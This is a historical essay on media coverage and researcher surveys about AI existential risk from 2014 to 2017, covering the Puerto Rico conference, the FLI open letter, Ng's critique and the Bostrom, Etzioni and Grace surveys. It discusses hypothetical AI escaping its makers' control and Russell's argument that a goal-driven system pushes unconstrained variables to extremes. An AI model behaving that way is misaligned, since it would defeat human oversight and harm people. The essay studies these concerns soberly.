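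This debate was more useful than the one about Kurzweil's curves, because Bostrom's conclusion did not depend on a particular year. He thought human-level AI had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by the middle of the century, but that it could also come considerably sooner or much later.

### Did the dates disappear?

The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, an opinion article from May 2014, had four authors, but its headline named only Hawking. It left out Stuart Russell, the only AI researcher among them, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek.

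The four men used the release of the Johnny Depp film *Transcendence* to argue that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake. They cited Good and Vinge but did not mention Kurzweil. They also made the point about control that Kurzweil and Grossman had cut from Good's passage. They wrote that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, but the long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". They expected great achievements in the coming decades but gave no year for any of them.

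Musk was less careful. In August he tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk* repeated the tweet two months later, when he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that AI might be humanity's "biggest existential threat". Time covered the MIT speech in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (Kedmey, 2014). The Time report doesn't give a date for the singularity or mention Kurzweil. It also doesn't explain why an AI might escape its makers' control, and only quotes Musk's comparison with a man who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon.

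Hawking's best-known warning came in December, when the BBC asked him about the new software he used to speak. He replied with a short version of Good's argument, saying that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" because it would redesign itself faster and faster and people could not compete. In the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, only Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, predicted when full AI would arrive. He expected it in the next few decades and was betting that it would be a good thing.

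Musk did give a date once, in a November 2014 comment on Edge.org, a website for essays on science and technology. He warned that something "seriously dangerous" could happen within five years, or ten at most. He also wrote that AI was improving at a pace "close to exponential", which sounded like Kurzweil, but both of his deadlines fell before Kurzweil's date of 2029. The comment disappeared within minutes, but reporters had already seen it. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* kept to his words, while Business Insider's *ELON MUSK: Killer Robots Will Be Here Within Five Years* added robots, which he hadn't mentioned in the comment.

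Kurzweil's predicted dates also stayed in the news. On December 19 he published *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence* in Time. Business Insider's *KURZWEIL: Human-Level AI Is Coming By 2029* summarized the article and contrasted it with the warnings from Musk and Hawking. Kurzweil was now the reassuring figure, who thought there was time to build safeguards and pointed out that humanity had survived nuclear power and biotechnology. The reporter then turned to Bostrom, who said nobody could know the date. In 2016 Clifford, writing for Entrepreneur, still presented Kurzweil and his 2029 date as the optimistic alternative to Hawking and Musk.

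In 2007, the AP attributed Kurzweil's predicted date to the Singularity Institute. By the end of 2014, reporters were more likely to treat Kurzweil and the people worried about AI as opponents, at least in these few articles, which can't show how common the change was. Yudkowsky had tried to explain the difference in 2007 by carefully defining three schools of thought, but it was easier to convey once each side had its own celebrity. The Business Insider headline about killer robots still gave readers a forecast that was as precise as any of Kurzweil's and less carefully argued.

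### A closed meeting and an open letter

On January 2, 2015, about 70 people began to arrive at a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a long weekend of talks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers kept reporters out to allow candid discussion, and nobody could share another participant's remarks without permission. The institute had planned the meeting for at least six months without telling the press.

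The organising committee for the Puerto Rico conference included Russell, the founders of DeepMind, and Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired AAAI's sceptical panel in 2009. In a three-hour session titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave talks, and Vinge and Yudkowsky joined the discussion. The programme does not list Kurzweil as a speaker or panelist, whereas the Singularity Institute had promoted its 2009 Summit with a press release that quoted only him. The organisers talked to the researchers first and to journalists afterwards.

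Wired reported Musk's presence anyway. Its 2015 article *Artificial Intelligence Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World’s Brightest Minds* opened with him on stage discussing an intelligence explosion, and called it remarkable that someone so prominent was speaking at a conference on AI ethics, "long the domain of obscure academics".

On January 11 the Future of Life Institute released the letter that came out of the meeting, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). It is short and mild. Its signatories wrote that AI had made remarkable progress in tasks such as speech recognition and image classification, and that the potential benefits were huge. They wanted research on how to get those benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls", and mentioned AAAI's panel as a precedent. Their main demand was that "our AI systems must do what we want them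 to do". The letter does not give a date, mention superintelligence or suggest that anyone should slow down. A longer attached document set out possible research projects, including some on the danger of losing control.

News organisations gave the open letter very different headlines. The news agency AFP's, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), was accurate. The technology site CNET chose a more dramatic one, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015). Statt began by reassuring readers that a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind" was still decades away. He then wrote that experts were preparing for "when -- not if" machines become smarter than people, but the signatories had made neither prediction.

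The BBC's headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, was wrong, because the letter's signatories had recommended "expanded research". The article itself was better. It covered job losses in the short term and, in the long term, the damage an AI in charge of infrastructure might do if it broke down. But it quoted nobody who had worked on the letter and ended with Hawking's remarks from December about the end of the human race, so a reader could easily have thought the letter made the same prediction.

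Hardly any of this coverage had to do with Kurzweil. It came closest to the old confusion in Gizmodo's *How AI Could Ruin Humanity, According to Smart Humans*, whose writer remarked that some scientists "might roll their eyes at any mention of a Singularity". The letter doesn't contain the word, so the writer introduced it while assuming that some scientists might dislike it.

### Sofge's complaint and his correction

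The journalist Erik Sofge attacked the coverage that week in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He called the BBC's headline a falsehood and told readers that many journalists were lying to them. He pointed out that neither CNET nor the BBC had interviewed anyone who helped write the letter. Reporters had instead reused old quotations from Musk and Hawking, whom he called "the collective voice of AI panic".

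Sofge did call some of the people involved. Selman said that the popular press "goes for this really extreme angle of superintelligence, and AI taking over". He and his colleagues were trying to show that this was one thing people could worry about, "but it's not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed that reporters had focused almost entirely on superintelligence. The organisers had wanted to show that AI researchers were "a community of responsible people".

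Selman also had a scientific reason for doubting an intelligence explosion, which didn't depend on whether the headlines were accurate. He said that adding computing power does not bring a matching increase in ability when a problem grows exponentially. If each extra variable doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables, because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024. An AI that made itself a thousand times faster might therefore be only slightly better at the problems that matter. Selman still considered the subject credible enough for "a few people" to study whether such an explosion was possible, much as theoretical physicists might calculate the effects of a cosmic disaster.

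Sofge soon corrected his claim that the institute was in no particular hurry to explore superintelligence. After Musk announced his $10 million for the institute's research programme, Sofge added a note admitting that he had "underplayed FLI's interest in taking immediate action related to superintelligence". He could have inferred that interest from who was involved. Selman was giving his own view, and probably that of most AI researchers, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who thought superintelligence might end human life, had signed the same letter. Its wording was broad enough for all of them. Sofge had played down the most frightening concern behind the letter, which CNET and the BBC had emphasised.

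Despite any unhappiness with the publicity, the institute included some of it in its announcement of the letter. Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015) lists the BBC and CNET under "sample media coverage".

Researchers still signed the open letter despite the headlines. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported just over 70 signatures on the day of release. When AAAI's magazine later printed the letter, an editor's note in its version of *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reported nearly 7,000, including those of many AAAI Fellows. Most people therefore signed after the coverage, and some may have heard of the letter through it. The prominent signatories included Dietterich, then president of AAAI, Horvitz, a former president, and the three best-known figures in deep learning, Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun. Signing did not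 commit them to much, since an engineer who wanted self-driving cars to brake reliably could agree with every sentence of the letter.

### What researchers disliked about the journalism

Machine learning researchers were complaining about the press before the letter came out, but mainly about other issues. In October 2014, Lee Gomes interviewed Michael Jordan of Berkeley, one of the field's most respected researchers, for IEEE Spectrum. In Gomes (2014), *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data*, Jordan said it was "patently false" that deep learning relies on an understanding of how the brain works. He feared that exaggerated promises about data analysis would lead to a collapse in funding. When Gomes protested that academics were often desperate for journalists to write about them, Jordan agreed, saying, "Yes, it's a partnership." He was unhappy with how the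 magazine presented the interview and published a response.

LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, shared this dislike. In an interview excerpted in *Brains, real and metaphorical*, he told Gomes that his least favourite description of deep learning was "It works just like the brain". He said it gave the technique an aura of magic, and that the field had already been through several AI winters because people "claimed things they couldn't deliver". These men worried about press coverage that made AI look too good. They saw the same fault in stories about an AI that could destroy humanity, which also implied that the technology was far more capable than it was.

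Both were also asked about the singularity, and neither had much respect for it. Jordan said that, luckily, he never met people who believed in it. He considered it part philosophy and part literature, and he never saw its supporters produce "algorithmic ideas" that he could use. LeCun told Gomes that Kurzweil had "not contributed anything to the science of AI", as far as he could tell, and that apparently exponential progress always runs into some limit. Yet when Piatetsky (2014), in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*, asked whether AI would get as far as Kurzweil's singularity, LeCun answered that intelligent machines were "clearly a matter of time". He also signed the letter, so his low opinion of Kurzweil did not stop him from supporting research on making AI safe, at least when the request came from colleagues and did not use Kurzweil's ideas.

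The fullest complaint came from Zachary Lipton, who was finishing a doctorate in machine learning at the University of California San Diego. *The AI Misinformation Epidemic* (2017) announced his series of essays on self-appointed experts, futurists and the failures of the press. While blogging for a data science site, he had found that articles on deep learning drew about ten times as many readers as articles on other subjects, which gave writers a strong reason to produce them whether or not they understood the field. He thought most of the coverage was rubbish, though he named a few reporters who did it well. His example of the worst kind was a Vanity Fair article about Musk and Hassabis.

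Lipton also wrote that when he told educated people what he did for a living, their next question was "with startling regularity" about the singularity, which he called "a quasi-religious event with no reliable definition or connection to science", popularized by Kurzweil. This was more than two years after Hawking and Musk had become the main people warning about AI. Lipton is one witness, and he was writing to complain, but if his experience was typical, the new spokesmen had changed what journalists wrote much faster than they changed what people associated with AI.

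One of Lipton's readers thought that he, too, was conflating different versions of the singularity. The commenter disliked Kurzweil's version, wanted to read informed criticism of Yudkowsky's, and complained that critics "smear them all together". To make the point, the commenter pasted in Yudkowsky's ten-year-old paragraph about "Singularity paste". In another comment, Lipton said that talk of sentient machines did harm by distracting people from algorithms that discriminate, lost jobs, and recommendation systems that optimize only for clicks.

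### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the most quoted dismissal of the danger. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". People might colonise Mars in a few hundred years, he said, and overpopulation might then kill many of them, but no one could do anything useful about it yet.

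Some of Ng's remarks were a response to newspaper coverage. He said he saw no path from current software to software that would "turn evil", and that most people he talked to did not think the field was on the way to sentience. Safety researchers had not claimed that AI was heading toward either evil or sentience. Two months earlier, Muehlhauser, still MIRI's director, had written in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* that an advanced AI probably would not "wake up" or become malicious.

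The rest of Ng's objection was a real disagreement. Ng thought evil AI was hundreds or even thousands of years away because machines learn much less efficiently than people. Translation systems had trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and were still much worse than human translators. He also thought the problem was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that".

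Russell and his co-authors had already answered the first part in May 2014. If a superior alien civilisation sent a message that it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, people would use the time to prepare rather than reply "call us when you get here" and leave the lights on. The argument holds even if AI will not arrive soon, as long as preparation takes long enough that waiting is risky. Muehlhauser likewise wrote that the case for working on the danger does not assume that human-level AI is near or that progress is exponential. He and Bostrom both expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but thought that making it safe could take several decades. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, allowed that it might even be centuries away, but added that "we need that time."

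Timing still matters in this version of the argument. Suppose the safety research would take thirty years. Someone who is certain that human-level AI is three hundred years away can leave the research to a later generation. But someone whose best guess is three hundred years, and who also sees a one in ten chance that human-level AI will arrive in less than thirty, has a good reason to start now. Ng sounded closer to the second person than his joke suggests. He said "I don't know" when he gave his figures, and he did not answer when the interviewer asked about sentient AI in forty years.

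The alien message analogy doesn't address Ng's other point, that there was nothing useful to do yet. The letter's signatories asserted that there were "concrete research directions that can be pursued today", and the attached document listed some. It was much harder to say in 2015 whether those projects would help to control a superintelligence or only make ordinary software more reliable.

The computer scientists Devdatt Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin separated criticism of the coverage from criticism of the argument better than most. In 2017 they wrote that the media had "grossly distorted and hyped" the letter, then turned to the argument itself, starting with Kurzweil. They argued that faster chips do not bring equally fast progress in AI, because progress comes in irregular spurts and recent successes had been in narrow tasks with plenty of labelled data. That is a sound objection to Kurzweil,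 but Muehlhauser had already agreed that hardware trends are little help in predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

Dubhashi and Lappin found Bostrom's argument "more subtle", but wrote that much of it seemed to rest on "mere logical possibility". They argued that scientists understand climate change well enough to estimate the danger and plan a response, but that nobody understood superintelligence well enough to do either. They thought the chance of superintelligence was exceedingly small for the foreseeable future. This criticism can't be blamed on bad reporting, since they knew Bostrom's argument and described it fairly. Even so, they explained Kurzweil's exponential curves before they got to Bostrom.

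Ng continued to use the Mars comparison. Fortune (2016) reported that at a conference in March 2016 he said he did not object to other people "starting committees to study this" but did not want to be on one. He had served on such a committee in 2009, as a member of AAAI's panel.

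## What did surveys of AI researchers find?

By 2015, journalists writing about whether AI researchers took the danger seriously could quote a famous researcher on either side. Articles that dismissed the danger usually quoted Ng and LeCun. In May, the blogger Scott Alexander replied to several of these articles with *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a Slate Star Codex post listing researchers who were concerned.

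Alexander recalled that in about 2007 most people told him to come back when someone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in the danger. After Hawking, Musk and Gates spoke up, people told him that no real experts believed in it. He listed ten living researchers, including Russell, McAllester, Legg, Schmidhuber and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote a leading textbook on programs that learn by trial and error.

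The list included only researchers who had made several strong statements supporting a near-term singularity, extreme risk from superintelligent AI, or both, which excluded skeptics such as Ng. It shows that some respected researchers were concerned, which refutes the claim that none were, but it doesn't show whether they were one in a hundred or one in two. Articles that quoted only Ng and LeCun likewise couldn't show how common their views were. *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (Grace, 2017) made this point about all such collections of quotations, because readers don't know how many names there were to choose from.

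Alexander's rule also grouped belief in the singularity with concern about its danger. Hans Moravec, a roboticist on the list, welcomed intelligent machines as humanity's heirs. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London who was also on the list, had taken the singularity very seriously since 2006, partly because of Kurzweil's book. He found it "sensational but on the whole extremely compelling", though he did not count himself among the great optimists. So Kurzweil helped win over at least one established researcher. But Davison began by saying that he was going out on a limb "in the proper scientific circles", which suggests he thought he might lose some colleagues' respect by admitting it.

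If other researchers felt the same way, their public statements are a poor guide to what they thought. Russell reported that senior people who had never shown concern in public were telling him privately that the field should take the issue very seriously. An anonymous survey can reach such people, as well as the many researchers journalists never interview.

### Four groups in 2012 and 2013

Bostrom had already run a survey with Vincent Müller, another philosopher. They emailed a short questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as AI able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They coined this term and deliberately kept "singularity" out of the questions because they thought familiar terms would link the questionnaire to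 particular groups or opinions. Muehlhauser had worried about the same word a few months earlier, when he asked for new names for the Singularity Institute.

In all, 170 people replied, a response rate of 31%. For each group, the table gives the median year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the average probability they gave to a bad or extremely bad long-run outcome for humanity.

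| Group | Replies | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI by | Chance of a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 35% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 36% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 | 19% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 21% |

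Across all 170 respondents, the median year was 2040 and the estimated chance of a bad outcome was 31%. Those figures heavily reflect the views of people who attended the conferences on general AI, who were the most willing to answer and made up 42% of the replies. They had chosen to work on the subject of the questions. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who later ran a similar survey, objected that only 29 of the 170 were leading experts (Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*).

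The two groups made up mostly of working AI researchers put the chance of a bad outcome at about one in five. That is well below the headline figure, but still high for people judging the goal of their own field. The most-cited authors also gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2024, so they thought Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI was possible, though they were much less sure of it than he was.

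But 71 of the 100 most-cited authors did not reply, and they may have thought differently. The invitation said that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book and gave its title, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, so a researcher who thought the subject was nonsense had good reason not to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, replied that he would not think of answering "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. The two from the most-cited group expected HLMI earlier than their colleagues, which is mildly reassuring, but two answers are too few to show what the rest of the 71 thought.

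### Etzioni's 80 fellows

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, doubted Bostrom's figures and ran a survey to check them. In March 2016, AAAI sent an anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for long and significant contributions to the field. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows (41%) replied. The last column of the table converts the percentages into numbers of respondents.

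| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results that September under the headline that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away is "beyond the foreseeable horizon". By that reasoning, 74 of the 80 respondents were unworried, since 54 chose "more than 25 years" and 20 chose "never".

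The 54 fellows who chose "more than 25 years" could have held very different views, however. One might have seen a 30% chance of superintelligence within 25 years and a 70% chance that it would come later. The survey allowed only one answer, so that fellow would have picked the likelier one, but hardly anyone would call a 30% chance of something so dangerous negligible. Another might have been sure that superintelligence was 40 years away and thought that making it safe would take all 40. A third might have expected it in 500 years and given it no thought. Etzioni asked no second question that could distinguish these views.

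Russell was one of the 54 who had answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, said so in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat to humanity, whereas Bostrom had. More than half of the most-cited authors who answered Bostrom's survey gave at least a 15% chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome. Russell and Dafoe added that Etzioni's headline could equally have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable, since 60 of his 80 respondents expected it at some point.

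Dafoe and Russell also thought that Etzioni had misunderstood the argument of *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had written that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was near, and he thought the experts in his own survey gave too little weight to late dates. He would probably have given the same answer as Russell in Etzioni's survey. By Etzioni's logic, they wrote, people should also ignore climate change, because its worst effects are decades away. Etzioni had complained that pessimists forget the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. They replied that an engineer who studies nuclear meltdowns is not forgetting about cheap electricity.

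They were right about the main point, but their own evidence was thin, since more than half of 29 respondents could mean as few as 15 people. They also overstated the agreement between the two surveys by calling them entirely consistent. A quarter of Etzioni's fellows said superintelligence would never arrive, while only 4% of Bostrom's respondents said the chance of HLMI would never reach 50%. Superintelligence is harder to achieve than HLMI, so the two answers can be reconciled, but Walsh found the surveys difficult to compare. The 20 fellows who answered "never" are the best evidence in Etzioni's survey for his own view, because they rejected the premise of Bostrom's argument and not just its timing.

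In a response that November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He still disagreed on many details, but he said that he, Dafoe and Russell all thought the media had misrepresented the implications of Bostrom's work. Etzioni had complained about news coverage in his original article, and Dafoe and Russell had complained about reporters who wrote as if the danger came from machines turning conscious and malevolent. But Etzioni had himself mistaken predictions of a distant date for a lack of concern. He could not blame the press for that, because he had Bostrom's book and had quoted from it in his survey question.

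### Machine learning researchers in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) came closest to surveying the people whose opinions mattered most to safety researchers. In May and June 2016, the team wrote to all 1,634 researchers with papers at the 2015 NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. The invitation did not mention the subject, and one in ten respondents received $250, which made it less likely that only people with strong views about AI would answer.

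The respondents had spent fewer years in the field than a sample of those who did not reply, 8.6 against 11.1 on average, and their work had been cited less often. The survey team also had an interest in the answers, since several members worked for AI Impacts or the Future of Humanity Institute, and its funders included the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that respondents learned of one such connection only from the closing message, which listed MIRI as the employer of Grace and Salvatier.

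To ask about the danger, the team quoted a short argument by Russell. He says the primary concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions. He then combines Bostrom's worry about badly chosen goals with Omohundro's argument about self-protection and resources. If a system sets values for *n* variables but its goal depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extremes, because its goal places no limits on them. In Russell's words, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". For example, a program that sets a city's traffic lights only to shorten car journeys might make pedestrians wait for an hour, since their waiting time does not affect its score.

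Respondents then said whether the argument pointed at an important problem:

- 11% said that it was not a real problem, and 19% that it was not an important one
- 31% said that it was moderately important
- 34% said that it was very important, and 5% that it was among the most important problems in the field

But when the team asked how valuable it was to work on the problem now, compared with other problems in AI, 63% said it was less or much less valuable, 28% said it was as valuable, and about 8% said it was more valuable.

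Since 70% considered the problem at least moderately important and 63% thought work on it now less valuable, at least a third of respondents must have held both opinions, if the same people answered both questions. This is close to the view Ng expressed with his joke about Mars, without the dismissive tone. Alexander had similarly guessed in 2015 that researchers disagreed mainly about when to start preparing.

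These answers also bear on whether association with the singularity was holding safety research back. Russell's text does not use the word or give any dates. In a June 2017 review of the survey on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander described the text as basically the standard argument of Bostrom and Yudkowsky in a "very normal-sounding and non-threatening way". Alexander, who disclosed that he was in a relationship with Grace, concluded that anyone who said real AI researchers didn't believe in safety research was now "just empirically wrong". Most machine learning researchers would accept a good part of the argument, at least when it came from Russell, a co-author of their textbook.

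The survey can't show how much the wording helped, because everyone who got the question read the same version. If Grace and her colleagues had given half of the respondents the same argument under Yudkowsky's name, or with an opening sentence about the singularity, they could have compared the two halves to measure how much the association reduced support for the argument. That would have been a better test than any of the anecdotes about the institute's name.

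Half of the respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was unlikely to be broadly correct, and 29% thought it likely. The survey described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. AAAI's panel had also been sceptical of the idea overall in 2009. The survey's median respondent still gave a 5% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have an extremely bad result, such as human extinction. Almost half (48%) wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI, and 12% wanted less.

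### How much the dates are worth

Grace and her colleagues defined HLMI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, respondents gave this a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061. The team asked some of them when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Those respondents put the 50% point 122 years away, even though machines that could do every task could also do every job.

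AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) found that the median estimate of the chance that, within 20 years, machines would manage every task was 10%, while the median for every occupation was 0.01%. Researchers who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 44 years sooner than those who had studied in North America.

Most machine learning researchers evidently had no firm opinion about when human-level AI would arrive. Their uncertainty counts against both Kurzweil's belief that he could predict the year and the claim that experts knew the danger was centuries away.

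### Questions about the press

None of these three surveys included a question about what respondents had read or seen in the news. Grace's team came closest by asking how much thought people had given to the arrival of HLMI, and 28% chose the middle answer, which came with the example "I read something about it now and again". Those respondents could have been reading *Time*, a blog or a scientific journal.

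The team also asked whether researchers attributed other people's worries about AI to misunderstandings. Grace (2017) explained in *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?* that people who worried about AI did not really know why researchers disagreed with them. Of the 118 researchers asked, 74 described a misunderstanding in their own words. AI Impacts sorted the answers and found that five blamed poor reporting and seven blamed fiction. More said that people overestimated current AI or underestimated how far away general AI was.

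Those numbers are small if journalism was a major grievance among researchers, as it was for Lipton and LeCun. Respondents who complained that the public overestimates AI may well have had newspapers in mind, but they didn't say so. The question was also about the public's mistakes, so a researcher who had ignored safety work for years because of press coverage would have had no reason to mention it.

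The surveys can't show how opinion changed after Kurzweil's book came out in 2005, because nobody asked similar groups the same question over the following years. The closest thing to a baseline is a vote at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, which Müller and Bostrom published years later. Of 123 people, 50 thought it would take machines more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 50 thought they never would. Polls in 2009 and 2011 had only 21 and 35 respondents, mostly people with a special interest in general AI.

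In a much older poll, from 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked British and American computer scientists about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered considered the risk negligible, and most of the others considered it substantial. So a good many computer scientists took the idea seriously decades before Kurzweil became famous. The surveys are consistent with concern fading after the AI winters and returning after 2012, but also with a large minority having been concerned all along and keeping quiet about it.

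### Later surveys

A consistent series of surveys starts only in 2016. Grace and colleagues repeated most of the 2016 questions in 2022 and 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares the results.

| Year of survey | Replies | 50% chance of HLMI by | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Want more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
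| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% | 68% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% | 70% |

Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date of HLMI moved by one year, while support for more safety research rose by 19 percentage points. In the following year, which included the launch of ChatGPT, the date moved 13 years closer, but support rose by only two points. If support had depended mainly on how near human-level AI seemed, it should have risen most in that last year. Different people answered each survey, and only 167 answered the question about priorities in 2016. That year's figure could therefore be off by about eight points, but the rise after 2016 is too large to be explained by sampling error.

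Support for Russell's argument also grew. In 2023, 54% of respondents called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, up from 39% in 2016. But they still did not generally consider it more valuable to work on than other problems. Most also thought that other people's concerns about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of the research.

Respondents' estimates varied widely around the 5% median for extremely bad outcomes. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Only 15% of the people contacted that year replied, according to AI Impacts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate team's 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, who gave a lower median of 2% for extremely bad outcomes and a 50% chance of human-level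 AI by 2060.

Newer studies have mostly surveyed other kinds of experts. The Forecasting Research Institute set up a standing panel in 2025, and *Introducing LEAP* reports that its experts gave, on average, a 23% chance of very rapid progress by 2030, with AI doing years of research in days or weeks. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that the question's wording did not support that summary. It also describes an earlier survey by the same institute, in which the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with some everyday risks for comparison, the median was 750,000 times lower, or about 1 in 15 million. The 5% in Grace's surveys also came from answers in percentages, so it shows that researchers did not rule out disaster, but it does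 not measure the risk.

### The forecasts in 2026

None of the 80 fellows in Etzioni's survey expected superintelligence within ten years. This was the first of their forecasts that could be checked, and it was correct. When the period ended in March 2026, no system was much smarter than the best people in practically every field.

Grace's respondents also predicted when AI would manage 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or winning at poker. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, judged that they had expected AI to reach nine of these milestones by early 2023 and that it had reached ten. He also calculated their Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). A perfect score is 0. The researchers scored 0.21, only slightly better than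 the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. They would have done worse if they had expected everything one and a half times later (0.26) or sooner (0.29), so they were not consistently too cautious or too hopeful.

Machines still can't do every task better and more cheaply than people, so we can't yet tell whether the 2061 forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is accurate.

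Neither of Kurzweil's main dates has arrived, but his 2029 prediction for the Turing test is no longer unusual. Grace and colleagues note that the median date for general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved to 2031 by 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which half of the forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Their median predictions for 2025 results on tests of AI research skills were mostly accurate, though they were not a sample of machine learning researchers. They also did not share Kurzweil's optimism, as three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

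## Why did more machine learning researchers accept safety work by 2017?

In 2009 AAAI's panel wanted to assure the public that radical outcomes from AI were unlikely. By 2016 most of the machine learning researchers who answered Grace's survey thought the danger Russell described was at least moderately important, and safety researchers had run a workshop at one of the field's main conferences. People who lived through the change gave four explanations for it: AI had improved, respected researchers had spoken up, safety researchers had turned their worries into technical problems, and the press had made the subject famous.

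If one of these was the main cause, it should show in when opinion changed and in what researchers say changed it.

| Main cause | When opinion should have changed | What researchers should say |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in machine learning | After 2012, when neural networks began to win competitions, and again after later breakthroughs | Machines did something I thought was far off |
| Endorsement | Soon after a respected researcher spoke up, whatever AI could do at the time | Someone I trust takes this seriously |
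| Technical restatement | Once there were problems a student could work on | Now I can see what to do about it |
| Press attention | After waves of coverage, especially in 2014 | I read about it, or people kept asking me |

These dates are close together, so they can't settle the question alone, but they do rule out some simple answers.

### Machines begin to see

Bart Selman gave the clearest account of a change of opinion among AI researchers in his talk at the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015. He had co-chaired the sceptical panel, and he recalled its general view that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. Five years later, he said, "a good fraction of AI researchers" felt differently. He thought the main reason was that machine perception was "starting to work (finally!)" after more than fifty years.

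Better perception mattered because researchers had spent those decades writing programs that could plan, reason and make decisions but relied on something else to describe the world to them. A planning program could work out how to fetch a cup if someone told it where the cup, the table and the door were, but no program could reliably get that information from a camera. Even Stanley, the self-driving car that Sebastian Thrun's team entered in a desert race in 2005, drove "blind", in Selman's words. Once neural networks could recognise objects, researchers could connect them to the older programs, so an advance in labelling photographs could change what someone expected of AI in general.

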